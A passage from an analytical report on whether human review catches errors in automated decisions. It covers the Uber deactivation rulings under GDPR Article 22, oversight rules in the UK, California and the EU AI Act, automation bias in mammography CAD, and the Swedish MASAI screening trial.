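| Assumption changed | Below 6% with AI flags alone | Below 6% with the combined design |
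|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can detect more kinds of error | 27 | 27 |

With flags alone, the share of detectable errors corrected is the detection rate multiplied by the correction rate, so the two rates matter equally. When both are 80%, 64% of detectable errors are corrected, and lowering either rate to 60% reduces that share to 48%. If both fell to 60%, which the simulation does not test, the share would be 36%. The kinds of error that the AI can detect matter more than either rate. A model that reads the case file cannot flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, however reliable it is with everything else.

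The cost advantage also depends on assumptions about reviewers. If they succeed in 80% of their ordinary searches instead of 50%, risk ranking costs 2.8 times as much as the combined design, rather than seven times. None of these rates comes from a test of an AI on real SNAP files. The simulation also treats a reviewer's success as independent from one error to the next, which would not hold for a reviewer who is tired or has just dismissed ten false flags.

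Failed corrections hurt the combined design more than missed flags do. If the AI flags nothing in a case, a reviewer may still search it later. If the AI flags something, the reviewer checks only that flag, so any other error gets through. Chohlas-Wood also simulated a version in which reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases too. This version brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but usually cost more.

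## Uber's driver deactivations and the legal test for meaningful review

Uber's software flagged drivers for possible fraud, and a team of employees decided which of them to deactivate permanently. Four deactivated drivers went to court in Amsterdam. The district court accepted the team's work as meaningful human review. Two years later, the court of appeal ruled that the same procedure was not meaningful review for three of the four.

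Uber's flags marked drivers as suspects, whereas the insurance office's flags mark doubtful letters. Uber's reviewers therefore had to catch false accusations. Drivers without a flag kept working, so for drivers, the flags' precision mattered more than their recall.

### What happened after a fraud flag

Uber told the courts that its software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to detect several kinds of fraud. Two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, according to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver, according to the summary of the first ruling in WageIndicator's *March 2021*. On paper this is a strong design, because the reviewers had to consult other evidence and either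 could block a deactivation.

Uber sent all four drivers a message saying that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only the message to the third driver described the behaviour behind the decision.

Uber told the district court that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal using protocols and its own experience, and in March 2021 the court found "on the basis of this explanation" that people had intervened meaningfully (De Clercq, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*). In the same month, the court required Ola, a similar company, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

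In April 2021 the district court ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers. Uber had accused drivers in that case of irregular trips and of using software to manipulate its app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports Uber's statement that this was a default judgment, given in its absence. If nobody presented Uber's side, the order is weak evidence about the quality of its human review.

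### Article 22 and the appeal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

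A company can't avoid Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click to approve them. Under guidelines that European regulators last revised in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies an automatic profile without influencing the result. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the test as requiring that human intervention be more than symbolic and that the person carrying it out have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also expect this person to consider all the relevant data.

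The drivers wanted Uber to explain its decisions. The court of appeal held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision covers only the fully automated decisions in Article 22. If the court had found that humans meaningfully reviewed the decisions, the drivers would therefore have lost the right to this information too.

The court ruled in April 2023. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but it had not shown that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to temporarily blocked drivers before deciding their cases. BDK Advokati writes that Uber also had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions on the first, second and fourth drivers. The third driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview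 before the deactivation, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible.

An interview can give the reviewer information that the software lacks. If a closed road caused a detour that looks like an attempt to inflate the fare, the driver can say so. But the reviewer may have made up her mind before the interview. The ruling does not establish that the third driver committed fraud or that the interview could have changed the result.

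It does not establish that the Kraków team approved every flag, either. Uber lost because it could not support its description of the team with evidence from the cases. A log like the one in *GAZE*, with each reviewer's decision and reasons, would have been much better evidence than the protocols. The most useful entries would have been those for drivers the software flagged and the team cleared.

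Uber also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything, and required Uber to provide information about the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The drivers' union, ADCU, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that the district court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers.

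Metikoš objects to the court's narrow reading of the right to information. Even when a person makes the final decision, an algorithm may have done much of the work leading to it, and the people affected would still want to know how it works. Austria's regulator had granted a request for this kind of explanation in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a meaningful reviewer no longer has to provide one, so the driver has to answer an accusation without knowing what raised the suspicion.

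### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL, the Dutch authority objected to Uber temporarily suspending drivers on suspicion of fraud and deactivating drivers with low customer ratings, either temporarily or permanently. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both practices.

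The events took place between 2018 and 2022. The grounds for suspicion included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority says Uber has since stopped the conduct, and Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

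In the fraud cases, the court of appeal considered permanent account closures, which Uber said two employees had approved, while the regulator considered suspensions that took effect before anyone had looked at the case. A company that suspends an account before reviewing the case cannot count the later review as human involvement in the suspension.

The insurance office could safely hold a flagged letter until the clerk reached it, because this delayed the customer by only a few hours. A driver whose account is on hold starts losing income immediately. Uber could have left flagged accounts open until a reviewer had looked at them, though this would have allowed some further fraud.

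Because the regulator found no human step, its decision gives little guidance on how thorough such a step must be. The regulator had addressed that question in draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land, reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. A reviewer who has that power but has never used it in several thousand cases would be hard to defend, unless the flags were almost always right.

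### Whether reviewing only flagged cases is enough

Article 22 applies to each decision separately. Uber could limit its review to flagged drivers because the others suffered no adverse decision. But an insurer's unflagged letters may include refusals. Suppose 30 of the 320 refuse a claim. If a refusal significantly affects a customer and no person has considered it, that decision is solely automated, even if the clerk read the 80 flagged letters carefully.

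The insurer could flag every refusal, even when the software is confident. Or it could rely on one of the exceptions and offer the customer a human review on request. Spot checks of unflagged refusals would involve a person only in the sampled decisions.

A flagged case can still fall under Article 22 if the reviewer mostly follows the flag. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud flag that reviewers almost always confirm.

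EU member states have until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive sets a stricter rule for drivers, requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. It also protects people who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing so, which removes one reason a reviewer may hesitate to overrule a flag. Article 22 may become looser. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would let companies use automated decisions for contracts even where a person could have decided instead, PPC Land reports.

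The UK has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must do, but ministers can specify cases that count or don't count as meaningful involvement. The Act lets organisations make many significant decisions without human involvement, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British insurer could therefore issue ordinary refusals without flagging them for human review, provided these safeguards work.

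California defines the human role more precisely. The state's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer doesn't meet all three conditions, the business can still automate the decision, but it must give notice, explain the decision on request, and usually let people opt out or appeal to a person. A clerk who sees only the finished letter would find it hard to meet the second condition.

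Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a well-tested flagging system could comply. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

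The Act treats systems that evaluate workers or decide on their dismissal as high-risk, but its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If ERAF consisted only of dozens of handwritten rules, Article 14 would not cover it, whereas Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data. Article 14 is also not yet in force. The EU has postponed its start for uses such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

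| Rule | Evidence that would support compliance | Review of flagged cases only |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Case records of what the reviewer consulted and when she overruled the system; proof of her authority and competence | Enough if every significant decision is flagged or falls under an exception |
| UK Act of 2025 | Similar records, plus an account of how much profiling shaped the decision | Often enough, if people can contest the unflagged decisions |
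| California's rules | Training in reading the output, records of the other information used, authority to change the decision | Allowed, but unflagged decisions carry duties such as notice and opt-out or appeal |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design documents, tests with real overseers, working override and stop functions | Possible if it suits the risk; not for remote biometric identification |

Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that this duty falls mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on the workplace where someone else uses the system.

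Knowing about automation bias may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), a follow-up to their flight experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training about the bias made participants less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no less likely to miss events the aid failed to announce. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If this holds outside the simulator, training could help a fraud team reject false flags, but a second reviewer adds less protection than Uber's procedure or the AI Act's biometric rule seems to rely on.

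### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks such rules can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made without a person, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong.

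Green argues from experiments that people mostly cannot. In his work with Yiling Chen, participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss their court date. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the algorithm and their own predictions were. Green says that explaining the score does not reliably help, because an explanation can lead people to trust wrong advice as well as right advice.

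Green argues that the requirement makes matters worse because an agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm it could not otherwise justify if it promises that an official will check the results. The official then takes the blame for the algorithm's errors. Uber is a private company, but its case gives Green's argument some support. In 2021 a description of the risk team was enough to defeat the drivers' claim, and two years passed before a higher court asked for evidence that the team had made a difference.

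Green's evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. A participant guessing whether a stranger will reoffend has little information beyond what the algorithm used, whereas a reviewer who telephones a driver can learn something new. Much of the research is also old by AI standards. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that most experiments in the survey by Vaccaro and others predate current language models, that many used simple classifiers, and that the results vary widely. They warn against applying the survey's average to today's systems.

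Green wants to move the burden of proof to the institution, though he does not propose removing people from decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests. The public or its representatives could then review this evidence and reject the system.

### Whether real review uses up the time saved

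Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, describe a further problem with language models in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026). Older police software produced a bounded result, such as a match between two faces, and its developers had to define a correct answer to build it. A language model that summarises witness statements produces free text, for which no such definition exists. Relins and Birks note that every sentence can be accurate while the summary as a whole misleads, because the model has left out or overemphasised some of the evidence. They also argue that AI which does the analysis itself erodes the human oversight meant to contain it.

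On this view, a reviewer cannot both save time and review properly. Suppose an officer needs 160 minutes to read forty witness statements and 60 minutes to write a summary, and an AI can write the summary in one minute. If she checks only whether the statements support each sentence of the summary, she may need 20 minutes and save more than three hours. But she will not notice that the AI left out the one witness who saw a different car. To catch that omission, she has to read all forty statements, and then she saves at most the hour of writing.

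In this example, the officer can read everything and still save an hour. How much time she saves depends on how long a result takes to check compared with how long it takes to produce. Checking a sum in an insurance letter takes far less time than writing the letter, but checking a summary for omissions takes nearly as long as reading the original. The time savings that make a police force want the tool come mostly from not reading the original, so the force will be under pressure to skip that reading.

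Selective review could partly solve this problem, because the officer would read the source material in full only for the summaries that software flags. The software must be able to recognise a bad summary, and nobody can measure its flag recall without defining what a bad summary is. A force could define and count specific faults, such as a missing witness, but misleading emphasis is much harder to count.

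Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is adequate evidence. They also recommend an independent national body that can produce this evidence. They argue from existing research and did not test officers at work, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

### Better conditions or measured results

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts part of the criticism. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes many common assumptions about human monitors as too optimistic. The EDPS still thinks organisations can design oversight well or badly. Its conditions for reviewers are close to those that Gaube and colleagues list, and the organisation has to provide the time, training and interface reviewers need to meet them.

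Conditions like these address Green's criticism where a review fails because the reviewer lacks time, access or authority. They are also fairly easy to inspect, since a regulator can check staffing, permissions and training records without waiting for a disputed case. But Uber's procedure already had several of them on paper, and an inspector who finds these conditions met still does not know whether reviewers catch errors.

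Other scholars would judge these systems by their results. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that governments should compare an automated system with the human process it would replace, which has errors and biases of its own. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise laws that add a person without specifying what the person is for. They want regulators to treat the person and the machine as one system and write rules for its performance. A law could build on both ideas by setting a maximum error rate and letting the organisation decide where people are needed.

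Suppose Uber's software flags 1,000 drivers, 900 of whom committed fraud and 100 of whom are innocent. If the reviewers confirm every flag, 10% of the closed accounts belong to innocent drivers. If they clear 80 of the innocent drivers and none of the guilty ones, 20 of the remaining 920 closures are wrong, or about 2.2%. If the law allowed 3%, the second team would pass and the first would fail, even though both have the same job description, training and authority. By the rule Lijo applies to audits, an inspector who checks 100 randomly chosen closures and finds no innocent driver can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%. A team with a true rate of 2.2% would often fail such a small audit, so it would need a larger sample to show that it meets the limit.

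Such a standard would also allow a fully automated system that wrongly closed only 2% of accounts. Under Article 22, a low error rate does not replace each person's claim to human consideration. The 20 innocent drivers still lose their accounts, however low the average. A lawmaker could both limit the error rate of the whole system and give every driver the right to answer the accusation before losing the account.

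Measuring the error rate requires knowing which drivers were innocent, which neither the software's flag nor the reviewer's approval establishes. Planting known false accusations can test whether reviewers notice them, but it does not measure the error rate in real cases. To measure that, Uber would have to reinvestigate a random sample of closed accounts more thoroughly than usual and ask the drivers for their side.

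## Computer marks on mammograms and the cancers they leave unmarked

Uber could have learned how many innocent drivers it had deactivated only by reopening closed cases. Breast screening routinely collects information about its mistakes. If a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, the tumour often causes symptoms before her next appointment, and a doctor diagnoses it. Doctors call a cancer that appears between screenings an interval cancer. Some were visible on the earlier X-rays and the radiologist missed them, while others were invisible or had not begun to grow.

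Radiologists recall a woman for further tests if her mammogram, a set of X-ray images of the breasts, looks suspicious. They find cancer in only about 5 or 6 of every 1,000 women they screen, so the prevalence effect makes them more likely to miss it. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, whereas American facilities usually rely on one.

### How computer-aided detection worked

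Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches a mammogram for patterns that can indicate cancer, such as specks of calcium or dense masses, and marks them. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the usual procedure. The radiologist first reads the mammogram unaided, then turns on the marks, checks whether she has overlooked anything, and revises her decision if necessary. The marks only direct her attention, and she decides whether a marked spot looks like cancer.

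Developers expected CAD to raise sensitivity (the share of cancers that lead to a recall) without lowering specificity, which would mean sending many more healthy women for tests. CAD seemed unable to cause a missed cancer, because radiologists were supposed to add findings after seeing the marks and never to drop them. One device's label warned users not to be "dissuaded from working up a finding" by a missing mark.

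R2 ImageChecker, the market leader in the early 2000s, marked around 90% of cancers in one evaluation but placed about two marks on each woman's mammogram. At that rate, 1,000 screenings would produce about 2,000 marks for five or six cancers, so flag precision, the share of marks that point to a cancer, would be below 1%.

Early tests still looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later had an interval cancer. CAD had marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31. With the marks, the radiologists recognised 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%.

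American regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance for older people, began paying extra for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

### Readers who did worse with the marks

A British trial tested ImageChecker with 50 film readers, who each judged 180 cases once with the marks and once without. On average, the marks did not significantly change sensitivity or specificity. But ImageChecker had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its misses.

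Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases with many more CAD errors for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). CAD had marked 10 of the 30 cancers in the right place, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers.

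This could have meant that the marks misled them or that the cancers were hard to see. To find out, Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without CAD, and those readers recalled 68%.

| What CAD did | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
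| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was largest for cancers without any marks. Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers knowing the correct answers, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the thirty cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six cancers, readers using CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

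Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the first one's results. The readers without CAD also did better on correctly marked cancers and recalled more healthy women, so they may have been more willing to recall anyone. That would explain part of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, since the gap for correctly marked ones was only 9 points. The handbook chapter also cites an experiment by Taplin and others that avoids this problem because the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without CAD. They too recalled fewer of the visible but unmarked cancers when they used CAD.

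The test set was also artificial. CAD missed two-thirds of the cancers in it, and the readers knew from the earlier trial that the software was usually sensitive. Few seem to have noticed that it was now missing more. Only ten answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

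### Why a missing mark reassures

Suppose 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, and CAD puts no marks on 5% of the mammograms with cancer and 30% of the healthy ones. These rates are invented but close to those in the British trial. About 8 in 1,000 women with marks on their mammograms would have cancer, hardly more than in the whole group, but only 1 in 1,000 women without marks would. The absence of marks therefore changes the odds of cancer much more than their presence does, and a radiologist who relaxes when she sees none has evidence for doing so.

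But that evidence is an average over easy and hard cancers, and she has to judge one particular shadow. Suppose she recalls any woman whose chance of cancer exceeds 5%, and she puts the chance for this shadow at 10% before considering the missing mark. On the average figures, the missing mark lowers the chance to about 2%, so she clears the woman. But if CAD misses 60% of cancers as faint as this shadow and leaves 70% of similar harmless shadows unmarked, the chance is still almost 9%, and she should recall the woman.

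In the British trial, CAD tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed without it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning the software to the cancers people overlook, even if this doesn't raise its average accuracy. Such tuning could also reduce false marks.

Their chapter describes three ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. The radiologist may search less thoroughly, as the automation bias experiments would predict. She may notice a shadow but decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. Or she may provisionally clear a doubtful case before turning on the marks, because she expects a mark to appear if she is wrong. In this third case, the outcome depends on the software even though she follows the procedure exactly and never withdraws a finding.

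A closer analysis of the British data supports the first two explanations. It covered 5,839 reports on 59 cancers and recorded which spots the readers had considered. When CAD left a cancer unmarked, readers using it were less likely to notice the spot or to judge it malignant. About 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, with or without CAD, were based on a harmless spot. These count as successes in a trial that measures only recalls, although the follow-up tests might examine the wrong place.

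Radiologists also find it hard to judge how reassuring a negative result should be. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, they considered the false-alarm rate when the software reported cancer but not when it reported none, though the rate matters in both cases. If the software in the example left 90% of healthy mammograms unmarked instead of 30%, the risk of cancer in an unmarked mammogram would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.3 in 1,000.

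An explicit all-clear may be worse than a missing mark. The experiments in *The message matters* replaced marks with a message about the whole mammogram. Participants missed more cancers when there was no message or when the message advised against recall. They relied on the software more when every mammogram had a message than when only some did.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms, when they searched first and saw the marks afterwards than when the marks were there from the start. However, they missed more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% instead of 6%. Alberdi and colleagues suggest requiring radiologists to record their own findings before the software shows its marks, and planting cases with wrong marks in the normal workload to remind them that the software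 makes mistakes.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

Experience gives radiologists some protection from wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* covers. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

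When the suggestion was right, all the groups chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%. The very experienced group had only five radiologists.

In the British CAD data, by contrast, the marks appeared to help less sensitive readers with easy cancers and to harm the most sensitive readers on difficult ones. The two results are compatible, because a weak reader misses most difficult cancers with or without CAD, while a strong reader may recognize one and then dismiss it because it is unmarked. A hospital therefore cannot assume that missing marks won't mislead its best radiologists.

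### CAD in routine practice

Seven of 43 mammography facilities in three American states adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. Afterwards they correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women, down from 90.2%, and their biopsy rate rose by about 20%. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the CAD period included only 156 women with cancer, so chance could explain the rise.

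Diagnostic Imaging reported that most radiologists disputed these results when they came out in 2007, though prominent ones agreed that misuse of CAD was worrying. A larger analysis, which NEJM Clinician summarised, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres. Specificity fell much less, from 91.9% to 91.4%, but sensitivity again did not change.

CAD did not help radiologists find more cancers on digital mammograms, even after they had used it for a year. Its defenders could therefore no longer attribute its poor results to film or to inexperience. From 2003 to 2009, 271 American radiologists read about 496,000 digital mammograms with CAD and 130,000 without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

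Some of these radiologists always used CAD and others never did, so differences in skill could have hidden a benefit, but 107 of them read mammograms both with and without it. Their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 3% to 71% lower). By the time these results appeared in 2015, CAD cost the United States more than $400 million a year.

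A small rise in the detection of many cancers can cancel out a large fall in the detection of a few. If CAD marks 90% of cancers and the marks raise their detection rate by 2 percentage points, an 18-point fall in the detection rate of the unmarked 10% cancels the gain. An average effect near zero therefore does not show that radiologists ignored the marks.

CAD looked better as a replacement for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports an English trial with 31,057 women. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers, and two readers without it found 87.7%. The single reader recalled slightly more women. Using CAD saved most of the second radiologist's reading without missing noticeably more cancers.

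### The MASAI trial

Newer software gives the whole examination a risk score, which a screening programme can use to decide how many radiologists read it. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this against the country's standard practice of two readers for every woman. Its software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious spots, so the trial combined this routing with a modern form of CAD.

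Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 women remained in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Both groups had the same examination. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

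| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 participants) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

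The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, and the recall figures from *Augmentation or erosion?*. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Standard practice needs two readings per examination, so the AI group averaged about 1.12, which means roughly one examination in eight got a second reader.

The trial mainly tested whether this saving would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The observed rate was 12% lower, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside the limit. The method passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers, because chance alone could easily produce the difference between 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other. Lund University,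 which ran the trial, nevertheless promises "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), large (38 compared with 48) or of more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and appeared across age groups and levels of breast density. It also appeared for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules.

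The trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Experience matters more with AI routing than with double reading, because a less experienced radiologist would read most examinations without a colleague to catch the cancers she missed.

### What interval cancers reveal

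Sensitivity in the trial is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published percentages imply that radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

If the extra cancers would all otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the two differences would be about equal. But most would probably have been found later, for instance at the next screening, or never. Sensitivity rises both when screening finds a growing cancer two years early, which may spare a woman harsher treatment, and when it finds one that would never have harmed her, which leads to treatment she didn't need.

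Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the position paper cites as a sign of real benefit. The next screening round would provide better evidence, because if AI only brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find by then.

A screening programme can count the cancers it found, the women it recalled and the hours it saved within weeks, but none of these counts directly shows how many cancers it missed. A programme that finds more cancers may still miss just as many. Interval cancers reveal some of the misses, but they can take up to two years to appear and are so rare that even data from 106,000 women gave an uncertain answer. Some of them were also impossible to see on the mammogram. An insurance office could similarly count later complaints about unflagged letters, though a customer who never learns that his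 deadline was wrong will not complain.

Testing software only on cancers that radiologists found can overstate its progress. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of Transpara on past Norwegian screenings. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% with the older version, which MASAI had used. For interval cancers, which were diagnosed after radiologists had found nothing at screening, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one.

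Routing by these scores could do harm. In the Norwegian data, the older version gave a score below 10 to about 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read those examinations. The same applies to more than half of the interval cancers, though two radiologists had already read those examinations without finding the cancer.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had earlier estimated how many interval cancers AI might prevent. They ran the software on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers, and two radiologists then judged whether each cancer had been visible. According to the summary in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the software gave 143 of the mammograms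 the top score. In 83 of these, or 19% of all 429, it had also located the cancer correctly and the radiologists could see at least slight signs of it. Marks on the top-scored mammograms could therefore have prevented at most about a fifth of the interval cancers, assuming that radiologists acted on every correct mark. The 12% reduction in MASAI is within that limit, though the trial's result is also compatible with no reduction.

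### Marking a spot and allocating readers

A mark affects how a radiologist judges one spot, so a missing mark can change her mind about something she has already seen. A routing score determines how many radiologists read an examination. If the score is wrongly low, one radiologist still reads the examination instead of two, whereas most of the insurance office's unflagged letters go out unread. In the catch-rate formula, d2 for a cancer without the top score is therefore the detection rate of one radiologist, which is why routing can save so much work without an obvious loss of safety.

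Even with routing, a radiologist who reads an examination without a second reader may infer that the software rated it low-risk, and search less carefully. MASAI measured the combined effect of routing, marks and any such reassurance, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, hid the AI's results from the radiologists so that the results could not reassure them. Two radiologists read every examination, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an examination with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This design found more cancers than double reading alone, but it does not reduce the radiologists' reading.

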